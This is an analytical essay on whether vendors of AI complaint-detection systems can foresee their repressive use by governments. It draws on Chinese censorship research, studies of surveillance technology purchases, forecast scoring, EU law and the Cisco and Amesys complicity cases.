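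OpenAI had found similar requests a few months earlier. Its *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that asked for assessments of the public opinion risks of petitioning, protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. The operators also wanted a design for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk notifications. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

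This is weaker evidence than Anthropic's. The vocabulary suggested people connected with China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they belonged to. A risk assessment can also have a harmless use, as when a transport department asks about crowds to prevent a crush. The design for following "key persons" is harder to explain this way, since Chinese police use that term for people on their watchlists.

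### Which complaints are dangerous to make

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that Chinese censors generally allowed even angry criticism of the state but removed posts that might bring people together. The researchers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before the censors could reach them, and went back repeatedly to see which had disappeared.

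The researchers searched 85 topics and found 87 sudden bursts of discussion. For each burst, they subtracted the percentage of posts that censors removed from the same topic at other times from the percentage removed during the burst. The difference would be around zero if censors had ignored the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with the potential for collective action, such as protests, but −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

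Censors were no more likely to remove a post because it criticised leaders, even if the criticism was vitriolic. During events that might bring people together, they removed posts supporting the government as well as posts criticising it. They also removed many posts about a false rumour that salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had set off a rush to the shops. On one local website, they removed every post supporting an environmental campaigner, even though the central government supported him too, probably because he had a record of organising people.

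These findings have limits. The data is from 2011, and Hu and colleagues describe tighter political control since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012. King and colleagues also didn't study arrests or threats. Police can still read a post that censors leave online, so its author isn't necessarily safe. Officers watched Zhang Yuqiao even though he was just one old man with a family grievance.

Jennifer Pan, one of the three researchers, later found that poor people could attract this attention without complaining. She studied dibao, a programme that guarantees poor households a minimum income. Vortherms (2022), in a review of Pan's *Welfare for Autocrats*, explains that the party's worry about unrest "seeped" into unrelated policies after members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement demonstrated in 1999. Local officials enrolled people they saw as potential troublemakers in dibao, making them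 more likely to receive help than equally poor people. The payments gave officials a reason to keep visiting and made the recipients dependent on them.

Pan drew on more than a hundred interviews, a field experiment and several surveys, so the evidence for the change is broad. How well the method worked is less certain. *Repressing with Social Assistance*, a chapter of the book, reports that it deterred specific activities but may not have reduced protest among these people on average. Vortherms also objects that Pan doesn't specify when such seepage is likely, so readers are left to suspect it in every area of policy. This also makes it hard for a vendor to know which Chinese departments are safe customers.

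This research suggests that the risk of making a complaint depends less on how angry it is than on what officials stand to lose. The risk is higher if many people share the complaint and could gather over it, if it blames the officials who will read it, or if it might reach their superiors. It is also higher if the writer is already on a list. A polite letter from thirty households about a demolition is much riskier than a complaint about shared bicycles, a subject that drew nearly 800 complaints in Yinchuan and on which even a very rude one was probably safe.

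If the vendor graded severity by angry language, the grade would be a poor guide to which residents are in danger. Even the weekly count by street could do harm. An official who fears protests would infer from forty flags on Mill Street that residents there share a grievance, and he could send officers to knock on doors without having a single name.

### Four questions about the buyer

The Chinese evidence suggests four questions that a vendor can put to any buyer, whatever the law requires it to check.

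**Who receives the names?** The answer should list every office that can see who complained, including offices that get the data through another system. In China, a hotline's full list might have to include the police. In the example, the city could say that 311 staff see account names so they can reply, and that the water department sees only streets.

The vendor should ask what powers each recipient of the output has over residents who complain, and prefer recipients who can repair things but can't punish anyone. Arrest is the obvious power, but dibao officials had influence because they controlled people's income. An American city also has power over residents because it issues licences, inspects restaurants and runs public housing.

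**Are officials punished for unrest?** The vendor can ask to see how the buyer assesses the staff who will use the system. The district that Hu and colleagues studied counts repeat petitions, among other things. That number falls when officials solve a problem, but also when the petitioner gives up or someone stops her. If the mayor's office wants the vendor to promise 20 per cent fewer complaints, the vendor could offer to measure completed repairs instead, since officials can't increase that number by frightening residents.

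A useful remedy lets complainants find out that they are on a list, get removed from it, and appeal to someone the list's owner doesn't control. Chinese police databases of "key persons" often provide none of these. People often aren't told they are in one, and experts told The New York Times that the authorities rarely remove anyone. Hu and colleagues add that Chinese courts may refuse to hear disputes with local governments over relocation.

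A city with independent courts and a free press would do well on these questions. Residents could sue if the police harassed them, and reporters could request the city's emails. Nobody would fire the head of the water department because people had marched about the water. A vendor would be right to see a large difference between this city and Tianjin's police.

But the questions can still lead to the wrong answer in places with courts and a free press. Police in Trinidad, Texas, arrested Jennifer Combs, and a grand jury later declined to indict her. A remedy that comes after an arrest may discourage the next one, but it doesn't prevent the first, and other residents may already have decided to keep quiet.

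Residents also can't challenge a list they don't know about. If an officer visits a woman who has complained three times, she may never learn that he came because she was on a morning list. The police in the example could truthfully say that she has a right to sue, even though nobody tells her about the list she could sue over.

The question about unrest can miss informal incentives. An American mayor isn't formally marked down for a protest, but he may lose an election over it, and a free press makes an embarrassing complaint more damaging to him. The press therefore gives him a reason both to treat critics properly and to want them to stop. A vendor that asks only about formal assessments will hear that there is nothing to worry about.

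Even if the city promises to keep the list from its own police, a federal agency with its own powers could demand the list or collect the same posts. This concern is plausible because ICE has requested daily summaries of negative references to itself.

Finally, the questions can make a buyer look worse than most of its work warrants. A typical Chinese hotline might do badly on all four, even though its staff spend their days on complaints about heating, parking and noise. If every careful vendor refused to supply it, residents would wait longer for repairs, and a less careful vendor might get the contract. A vendor can use the questions to identify buyers who could easily turn complaints against the people who make them, but not to estimate how many of those buyers will.

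## Estimating how likely repressive use is

To estimate how likely a customer is to turn a complaint list against residents, a vendor can start with the base rate, meaning how often governments use comparable products for repression. It can then adjust that rate for its own product and buyer, and record the result as a forecast that somebody can check later. Finding the base rate is the hardest step, because the closest published figures measure something other than repression.

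### Papers, patents and surveillance

One such figure comes from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. Nature published a version of the study in 2025.

A team of six read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line and recorded what kind of human data each dealt with. In 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents, the technology extracted data about people, usually about their bodies or faces. Only one paper and one patent dealt solely with things other than people. The rest used general words such as "objects".

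The researchers searched the patents for the whole collection for 57 words and phrases they took as signs of surveillance. Of the papers from the 1990s that had led to a patent, half had led to one containing such a term. For the 2010s the share was 79 per cent. Patents also cited many more papers from the 2010s, so the number of papers linked to surveillance in this way rose more than fivefold. At 74 per cent of the institutions examined, most papers that led to patents led to surveillance patents, so a few specialised laboratories can't explain the result.

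The list of words includes "surveillance" and "prison", but also "hand", "office", "street" and "ad", and a patent counts if it contains any one of them. The researchers read ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often refers to computer memory. Even so, a patent for a game that players control by waving a hand would count. This fits their definition of surveillance, which covers gathering or attending to any data that someone could connect to other people.

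But a vendor worried about repression needs to know how often a state coerces or intimidates its critics, and a surveillance patent is only indirect evidence of that. The patent's owner may never build the invention, or may sell it only to shops. If the police buy it, they may use it to look for a missing child. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says only that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance technologies. Kalluri and colleagues would reply that the mere possibility of monitoring can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. This is a good reason to worry about the patents, but the 79 per cent figure is still not an estimate of how often anyone was silenced.

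The share also depends on which papers a study counts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied papers from 2015 to 2019 and counted only work on algorithms, such as face recognition, that could help someone watch individuals or groups. A paper on a game controlled by hand gestures would probably not count. Anyone who quotes a base rate should therefore include the definition used.

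### When governments buy face recognition

Data on government purchases are closer to what the vendor needs. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 firms that make face-recognition software. They compared those purchases with 9,267 episodes of local unrest, including protests, demands and threats.

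When a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, had more unrest, its police and other security agencies bought more face recognition in the next quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure varies, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had barely increased before the unrest, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

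Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the unrest they could predict from the weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers, but it doesn't give the police a reason to buy software. The effect was larger in this analysis, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

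The software also seems to have reduced unrest. Weather that favoured protest normally led to more unrest, but the increase was about a quarter smaller where security agencies had already bought one standard deviation more AI. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the security services showed no clear effect of this kind. For a vendor, this is further evidence that it matters who receives a system's output.

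Of the 7,837 firms, 1,095 (14 per cent) won at least one contract from a security agency. Unlike a collection of scandals, this figure includes the firms that never sold to the police. But it measures sales rather than repressive use. Police also use face recognition to catch thieves, and the security agency category includes offices that run "smart city" projects. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe why an agency bought the software, and inferred a political motive from recent unrest.

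*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import this technology, relative to their imports of other advanced technologies. They were also more likely to import it from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies showed no such pattern.

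In raw numbers, though, mature democracies imported more, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for the other countries. The comparison with other technologies corrects for how much advanced technology a country buys in general. Without that correction, a vendor counting deals might conclude that democracies were the riskier customers.

### Adjusting the number and writing it down

None of these figures is the base rate for complaint detectors, so the vendor has to choose a starting point and admit it is a guess. If governments turn 5 per cent of comparable products against critics within five years, the starting odds of repressive use are 1 to 19.

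The vendor next considers the buyer. The mayor's office has asked for a ranking of the residents who complain most often. The vendor judges that such a request is four times as common among customers who later go after critics as among other customers, so it multiplies the odds by four:

4 / (4 + 19) ≈ 17 per cent

The likelihood of repressive use also depends on the product. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) points out that some robotics work is much more likely than other work to attract misuse, even though people can easily name general ways to misuse robots. Robot swarms offer more to a malicious actor than surgical robots do, and a mature software package takes less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper. By the same reasoning, a finished complaint detector with a police login is riskier than a published method for detecting complaints.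 If the vendor refuses to supply the ranking and removes the account names, and thinks this halves the odds, the estimate falls to 2 / (2 + 19), or about 10 per cent.

This estimate is less exact than the arithmetic makes it look. With a starting point of 1 per cent, the same two adjustments give 2 per cent, and with 20 per cent they give 33 per cent. The vendor should report the range of 2 to 33 per cent unless it has a good reason to prefer one starting point. It should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the mayor's office wants both a ranking and a police login as part of one plan, the second request should raise the estimate less than it would on its own.

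The written forecast has to be specific enough to turn out right or wrong. The vendor could write, "There is a 10 per cent chance that, by the end of 2031, someone acting for the city will have used the detector's output to threaten, question or punish a resident for criticising officials." The vendor should also name who will judge the outcome and what evidence they will accept. No one can score a warning that the detector "could be misused for surveillance", because it would be true whatever happened.

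### How well researchers foresee harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to discuss its possible consequences for society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10 per cent of all papers, and 25 per cent of theory papers, effectively opted out, for example by stating "Not applicable".

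The researchers found that statements on computer vision averaged 166 words, while those on language processing averaged 340. Most of that gap came from a single 4,337-word statement in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, but without it the language processing statements still averaged 223 words. The statements also contained more words related to benefits than to harms.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorts a random sample of 300 statements by theme. Efficiency came up in 90 statements and privacy, including surveillance, in 58. In some of those 58, researchers said their work would protect privacy, so fewer than one statement in five described surveillance as a risk.

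One paper argued that its method was unlikely to make misuse easier because it only improved on existing capabilities. Another argued nearly the opposite, that its technique would make certain devices cheaper and so could worsen surveillance. The second argument fits complaint detection better, because the main change there is also a fall in cost.

These two studies measured what authors chose to mention. Neither checked whether the predictions came true, which would be difficult because authors didn't have to give a date or a probability. In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. A recent version, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, lists surveillance as an example of a harmful use. Authors are asked to point out any direct path to such uses, but not to estimate how likely those uses are.

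Interviews help explain why many statements were so thin. Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American institutions for *That's important, but* (2023). Half were professors and half were doctoral students or postdocs. Eighteen said their own work had already had unintended consequences. All 20 thought it important to consider such consequences, but they did so only when a grant application or a conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

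One researcher had worked on a computer vision project that made it "easier for the NSA", an American intelligence agency, "to spy on people". The researcher hadn't anticipated that use, but had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". The funding source was a warning that took no technical foresight to recognize. Other researchers trusted their university's ethics board to catch such problems, although American rules don't allow these boards to review a project's effects on society.

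The interviews by Do and colleagues show that researchers rarely try to foresee misuse. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure accuracy, so it can't tell us how well researchers would do if they tried. Researchers who study the security of language technology don't seem to try much harder. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that misuse was the harm these researchers mentioned most, in 37 per cent of the works surveyed, but that most papers treated it as an afterthought, if at all.

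### Tools for imagining harm

*RiskLens* (2026) describes three tools meant to make this kind of thinking easier. AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures could hurt different groups of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. BLIP collects accounts of undesirable consequences from online articles, so researchers can look beyond the ones they already know.

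A fourth tool, Farsight, is for people prototyping AI applications. It shows them reports of past incidents that resemble their project, and suggests uses, affected people and harms. *Farsight* (2024) reports a test in which participants tried both the tool and existing resources. They came up with significantly more harms with Farsight, and the quality of those harms was about the same.

This test measured the number and quality of the harms people imagined, not the accuracy of predictions. A vendor that lists thirty harms instead of ten is less likely to overlook the police officer who reads the morning list. But listing more harms doesn't show whether the officer will act on the morning list, and many of the other harms may never happen. Farsight's users still had to judge how likely each suggested harm was.

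They also disagreed about whether to consider people who don't use a product, such as students who might feel left behind because they lack a tutoring app. Ignoring non-users would be a serious mistake with a complaint detector, since the residents whose posts it scans are not its users.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of forecasts about a different kind of harm. They tried to predict whether a model that seems safe in a small test will do something dangerous, such as help synthesize a dangerous chemical, once it has answered many more requests. For each test request, they estimated the probability that the model would behave dangerously. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added requests, so they could forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many.

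They could check their forecasts by sending the model more requests and looking at the answers. A vendor can't check a forecast of how mayors will use its detector by selling it to a thousand more cities. None of the studies described here scored a prediction about how a buyer would use a product.

### Scoring a forecast

If a vendor did write down such predictions, it could grade them with the Brier score. For each product, the vendor subtracts the outcome from the probability it gave, where the outcome is 1 if a government used the product for repression and 0 if not. It squares each difference, so that large errors count for more, and averages the squares over all the products. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

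Suppose the vendor gives each of ten products a 20 per cent chance of repressive use, and governments use two of them that way. The score is:

[2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 8 × (0.2 − 0)²] / 10 = (1.28 + 0.32) / 10 = 0.16

Someone who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. Beating that shows little skill, because a salesperson who said 0 per cent for every product would score 0.20. When repressive use is rare, people who always deny it get good scores. A fairer comparison is with someone who knows only the base rate and gives it for every product. That person would also score 0.16, so the vendor has predicted the right number of cases but has not shown any ability to tell which products were dangerous.

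A forecaster with that ability might have given 70 per cent to each of the two products that governments misused and 10 per cent to each of the other eight, which would have scored 0.026.

Ten products are also too few to tell skill from luck. If the true risk were only 5 per cent for each product, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance that two or more of the ten would be used for repression. A vendor that had estimated the risk at 20 per cent would then look well calibrated by accident.

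### Repressive uses that stay secret

All of these scores assume that the vendor knows what happened. But a police force that uses complaints to find critics has reason to hide it, even from the people it visits. Suppose governments secretly used two more of the ten products for repression. The scores change as follows:

| Forecast | Score from the two known cases | True score with two secret cases |
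|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent for every product | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 per cent for every product | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0 per cent for every product | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 70 per cent for the two known cases, 10 per cent for the rest | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The vendor that said 20 per cent appears to have scored better than the person who always said 50 per cent, but it actually scored worse. If the vendor learns from the apparent score, it will keep underestimating the risk.

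For the same reason, a product's clean record may be very weak evidence that it hasn't been used for repression. Suppose governments use 20 out of 100 products for repression, and outsiders discover a quarter of these cases. Five products are exposed and 95 have clean records, but 15 of those 95 have been used for repression. A clean record therefore lowers the estimate only from 20 per cent to about 16. If outsiders discovered nine cases in ten, a clean record would lower it to about 2 per cent. So the vendor should ask how hard anyone has looked before it takes comfort from finding no reports.

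People investigate repressive use more thoroughly in some countries than in others. The ACLU could ask Californian police for their records, but residents of many countries have no right to request police records. A simple count of known cases could therefore make open societies look worse than closed ones.

Even large datasets can miss the cases that matter most. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* leaves out contracts that provincial governments signed, but in Xinjiang, where officials have carried out mass detention, the provincial government issued almost 40 per cent of the security contracts. The trade study relied largely on deals that companies had announced. Some companies advertise sales even to governments such as Saudi Arabia's, but American firms may have kept other sales quiet. Beraja and colleagues repeated their comparisons without American exports and got very similar results,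 which makes the pattern more believable but doesn't show how many deals are missing.

### What a real test would need

To test whether developers can predict repressive use, researchers would have to collect forecasts before each sale. Vendors would register the product, its buyer and a dated estimate of the probability of repressive use. People outside the company would make their own forecasts from the same documents, and researchers would compare both sets with a simple base-rate forecast.

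Investigators who hadn't seen the forecasts would later look equally hard for repressive use of every product, including products nobody had complained about. They could send identical records requests to all the customers and interview residents whose posts the system had flagged. In countries where interviews would endanger residents, they would have to record the outcome as unknown rather than harmless.

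The test would need many products. If 5 per cent of sales led to repressive use, 200 sales would produce about ten cases, and the investigators would miss some of them. The forecasts also affect which sales take place. A vendor that forecasts a 60 per cent risk may refuse to sell, so its most alarming forecasts could not be tested unless a competitor sold the same buyer something similar.

Language models could make forecasts cheaply, and researchers could test them on past cases without waiting. But a model trained on news about Geofeedia has the outcome in its training data, which is a more extreme form of hindsight than a human reader's. A fair test would use only sales whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended. For five-year forecasts like the one about the city's detector, a register that opened in 2027 would produce its first full set of scores in 2032.

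## Deciding whether to sell, and what the law expects a seller to foresee

A vendor might carefully estimate a 10 per cent chance that someone will use the detector against a critic within five years, and it would still have to decide whether to sell. No law sets a percentage above which a sale becomes wrong. Lawmakers and judges have considered what a seller could have foreseen, what it knew, and sometimes what it wanted to happen. A vendor can pass one of these tests and fail another with the same contract.

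Suppose the vendor is based in the European Union and has three possible buyers. The service department of an EU city wants the morning list so it can repair things. An interior ministry outside the EU wants the same product to measure "citizen satisfaction", but it runs the national police, who have jailed people for criticising the government. A reseller wants a hundred licences and won't name its customers.

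### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates most systems according to their intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (a developer that puts a system on the market) describes in its instructions, technical documents, and sales materials and statements. If a vendor's manual says a system is for repairs but its salespeople offer it to the mayor as a way to watch his critics, then watching critics is also part of the intended purpose.

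The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A police officer opening the water department's list would fit this definition, even if the vendor couldn't foresee which officer would do it. So would linking the list to a police database.

But only providers of "high-risk" systems have to look for such misuse and reduce the risks it creates for health, safety and fundamental rights. A system is usually high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list, which includes profiling people in criminal investigations and deciding who gets public benefits. Sorting complaints for a repair crew isn't on the list. The duty therefore mostly doesn't apply to products that are sold for a harmless purpose but can be used for repression.

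The Act partly makes up for this by transferring responsibility. If the city later gives the detector to detectives for profiling suspects, the city becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The vendor must then help with information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the product into a high-risk system. It is reasonable to hold the city responsible for its own change, but a vendor can escape most of the remaining burden by adding that one sentence to its documentation.

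None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* includes law enforcement among the postponed uses. A vendor that sells a profiling tool to a European police force in December 2026 must still obey data protection law, but the AI Act doesn't yet require it to assess foreseeable misuse.

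The Act's first outright bans have applied since February 2025. Two more, on AI-made sexual images, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The earlier ban on social scoring is more relevant to complaints. It covers systems that evaluate people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or takes place in an unrelated setting. If the city ranked residents by how often they complained about the water and then sent health inspectors to the restaurants of those at the top, the ranking would probably break this rule.

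The Act also bans systems that sort people by political opinion, but only if they infer the opinion from biometric data such as faces or voices. A detector that infers it from a resident's posts is outside this ban. The Act also bans predicting, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. This ban doesn't cover a detector that only finds people who have criticised the mayor, because it doesn't predict crime.

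The Act doesn't cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption doesn't extend to ordinary policing, so a system that a security service shares with the police loses it. But governments that want to suppress dissent often describe it as a security threat, so a ministry that keeps the detector inside its security service can argue strongly that the Act doesn't apply.

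### What an exporter must be aware of

The AI Act mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU, so the foreign ministry's purchase falls largely outside it. Exports come under the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation, which controls goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, or that a government could use for surveillance. Exporters need a licence for products on its control list, which includes some systems for intercepting phone calls and monitoring internet traffic but not complaint detectors.

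Article 5 of the regulation covers unlisted cyber-surveillance products that are specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell it that such a product is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter is "aware" from its own checks that the product is intended for such a use, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

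According to 2024 guidance from the European Commission, an exporter is aware only if it has positive knowledge of the intended misuse, and the mere possibility of misuse isn't enough. The Commission adds that exporters must actively seek the information they need to assess the risk. A forecast of a 10 per cent chance of misuse would therefore not amount to awareness, but a ministry's request to rank "anti-government accounts" very likely would.

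A complaint detector is less clearly a cyber-surveillance product. It reads public posts, and the preamble to the regulation describes products for purely commercial purposes such as marketing and "user satisfaction" as generally free of these risks. The ministry described its order in almost the same words. But the Commission's guidance treats surveillance as covert when people can't objectively expect it, and someone who posts about brown water hardly expects the police to file the post under her name. A vendor that stores names and histories should ask the licensing authority whether the rules apply before exporting, because a "user satisfaction" label doesn't settle that.

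### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in 2011. They aren't legally binding, but they set a higher standard for vendors than the two EU laws do. Under the principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm to human rights. It should also try to prevent harm directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it didn't contribute to that harm.

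To do this, the company carries out human rights due diligence. It looks for actual and potential harms, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its actions worked and tells outsiders how it is dealing with the problem. Because the principles cover potential harms, the company can't dismiss a 10 per cent risk just because the harm probably won't happen. When it can't deal with everything at once, it should start with the harms that are most serious, affect the most people or are hardest to undo.

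The principles don't require the vendor to refuse every risky customer. The vendor should assess whether it has leverage, meaning the ability to change what the customer does, and whether it could get more. If it can't, it should consider ending the relationship, but it should also weigh the harm that leaving would do. The principles' weakness is that the vendor judges its own work, so it can write a thorough assessment, conclude that it has leverage over an interior ministry, and make the sale.

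### Cisco and the search for Falun Gong members

American courts spent 15 years considering whether victims of a foreign government can sue a company that helped the government find them. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the network equipment company Cisco in California in 2011. They said Cisco had designed and maintained much of the Golden Shield, a surveillance system that Chinese police used to identify them before detaining and torturing them. The claims never went to trial. At each stage, the judges assumed the claims were true and considered whether the law allowed the case to continue.

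The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco went beyond selling ordinary routers and built a library of "signatures", patterns of online activity that identified individual Falun Gong members, adding new ones through regular software updates. Its brochures allegedly offered help with *douzheng*, a Communist Party term for violent campaigns against the party's enemies. In a 2008 presentation examined by the Associated Press, Cisco claimed that its products could identify more than 90 per cent of Falun Gong material on the web (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*).

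The trial judge in the Northern District of California dismissed *Doe I et al v. Cisco Systems, Inc. et al* (2014). He accepted that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that Cisco customised the system for Chinese law enforcement, but found too weak a link between Cisco's acts in California and the abuses in China. Courthouse News reported that he also wrote that even if Cisco knew the police used the system to arrest people, nothing showed it knew that those arrested might then be tortured.

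An appeals court reversed most of that decision. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2023), a company aids and abets a violation of international law if it knowingly gives help that has a substantial effect on the violation. The company need only be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that its help will assist a crime, and needn't know which crime. The judges found that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to meet this standard. Shareholders had raised human rights concerns in seven years between 2002 and 2010, and the US State Department had reported on the torture every year since 1999.

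Cisco argued that the police could also use its tools lawfully. The Ninth Circuit responded by citing the case of two men convicted after the Second World War for selling the SS a gas made for killing lice, knowing that the SS would use it to kill people. Selling an ordinary product can therefore make someone an accomplice, depending on what the seller knows. Another defendant from that period was an accessory to murder because he had located Communist officials and handed over lists of them. Anyone whose product generates lists of names should be concerned, because judges have long treated finding the victims as substantial help.

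Two other American federal appeals courts had required purpose rather than knowledge, meaning that the seller must want to advance the abuse. A vendor that knows what the ministry will do, dislikes it and sells anyway would be liable under the knowledge standard but probably not under the purpose one.

The Supreme Court did not settle this disagreement. When it agreed to hear the case, it left out Cisco's question about knowledge and purpose and took only the questions about whether such suits could exist. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), decided on 23 June, it ruled that they could not. By six votes to three, the justices held that courts may not create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, the 1789 law on which the foreign plaintiffs relied. Two of the dissenters agreed with the majority that the separate law on torture victims doesn't cover people who merely aid torturers.

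The majority reasoned that such cases always affect foreign policy and that Congress is better placed to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of liability. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that both Congress and the executive had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong for years, so a suit against an American company would hardly disturb relations with China. David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, had supported the plaintiffs in court. He wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the ruling left no effective way to examine the claims under federal law.

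The ruling closed the main way foreign victims could sue an American seller in federal court. It doesn't establish that Cisco's alleged conduct was acceptable, that Cisco lacked knowledge, or that knowledge would be too low a standard if Congress passed a law allowing such suits.

### Amesys, Nexa and complicity in France

In France, criminal judges have been investigating similar questions since 2012. The French company Amesys sold surveillance technology to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya in 2007. It used deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic as well as its destination, and could secretly intercept messages. Two human rights groups, the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and the French League for Human Rights, filed a criminal complaint, and several Libyan victims later joined the case.

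The case moved slowly. According to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*, documents from Gaddafi's security services that surfaced in 2016 reportedly showed extensive use of the technology to track, arrest and torture opponents. The next year the judges made Amesys an assisted witness, a French status between witness and suspect. In 2021 they charged Amesys and some of its executives with complicity in torture. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld those charges in November 2022 but cancelled the charges against two employees, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports.

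A related investigation covers a sale to Egypt in 2014, after Abdel Fattah al-Sisi had taken power. The business was by then becoming Nexa Technologies. FIDH cites a report in the magazine *Télérama* that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders in order to sell to the new Egyptian government. Judges charged the company in 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French technology firm Nexa indicted for "complicity in torture and enforced disappearances"* (2021). The 2022 ruling on Amesys concerned Libya, so the Egyptian sale remained to be argued separately.

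Under the French criminal code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit a crime. In 2021, in a case about the cement maker Lafarge, France's highest court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity doesn't have to share the main offender's aims. Knowing about the crimes and helping with them is enough. The Ninth Circuit adopted a similar standard. But investigating judges need only serious or consistent evidence that a company may have taken part to charge it, so the 2022 ruling didn't decide what Amesys knew. FIDH explains that the judges must later either send the case to trial or dismiss it.

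FIDH and Amesys disagree about what the company knew in 2007. FIDH says Amesys knew Libya would use the technology against the opposition. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company's defence is that it made the deal while France and other Western countries were reaching out to Gaddafi, who visited the French president in Paris that year. This explains why the sale looked respectable, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that Amesys knew how the technology would be used, because a government can welcome a dictator for diplomatic reasons without believing that his police have stopped torturing people.

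### The same detector for three buyers

| Test | City service department | Foreign interior ministry | Reseller with unnamed customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: could the provider reasonably foresee the misuse? | The Act applies, but repairs aren't a high-risk purpose | The Act largely doesn't apply | It covers sales in the EU, according to the stated purpose |
| Dual-Use Regulation: is the exporter aware of intended repression? | Nothing leaves the EU | The vendor must notify if it is aware and the detector counts as cyber-surveillance | The vendor knows little but has a duty to check |
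| UN Guiding Principles: could the product be linked to harm? | Yes, so check who gets the names | Yes, and the harm could be grave | Yes, even through a middleman |
| Criminal complicity in France: did the seller knowingly help? | No crime is in view | Possibly, if the vendor knows what the police do to critics | Hard to prove |

The city is the easiest buyer to decide on. Neither EU law prevents the sale, and the vendor has no reason to think that anyone is planning a crime. The Guiding Principles still give the vendor a reason to ask what powers the buyer has and to leave out the ranking of frequent complainers. That ranking would bring the product closer to profiling, and possibly to the ban on social scoring, without helping the city fix its pipes.

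The vendor's legal risk in selling to the ministry depends heavily on details that the word "satisfaction" leaves out. If the police are known to torture the critics they arrest, and the vendor trains the detector to recognise criticism of the president, the vendor would be in serious legal danger under a knowledge standard. A charge of complicity is much less likely if the vendor sells an unmodified product and the police have only questioned people about their posts. Questioning people to frighten them into silence is still repression, but it is far less severe than the torture at the centre of both court cases, so a vendor can contribute to a good deal of repression with little risk of being taken to court.

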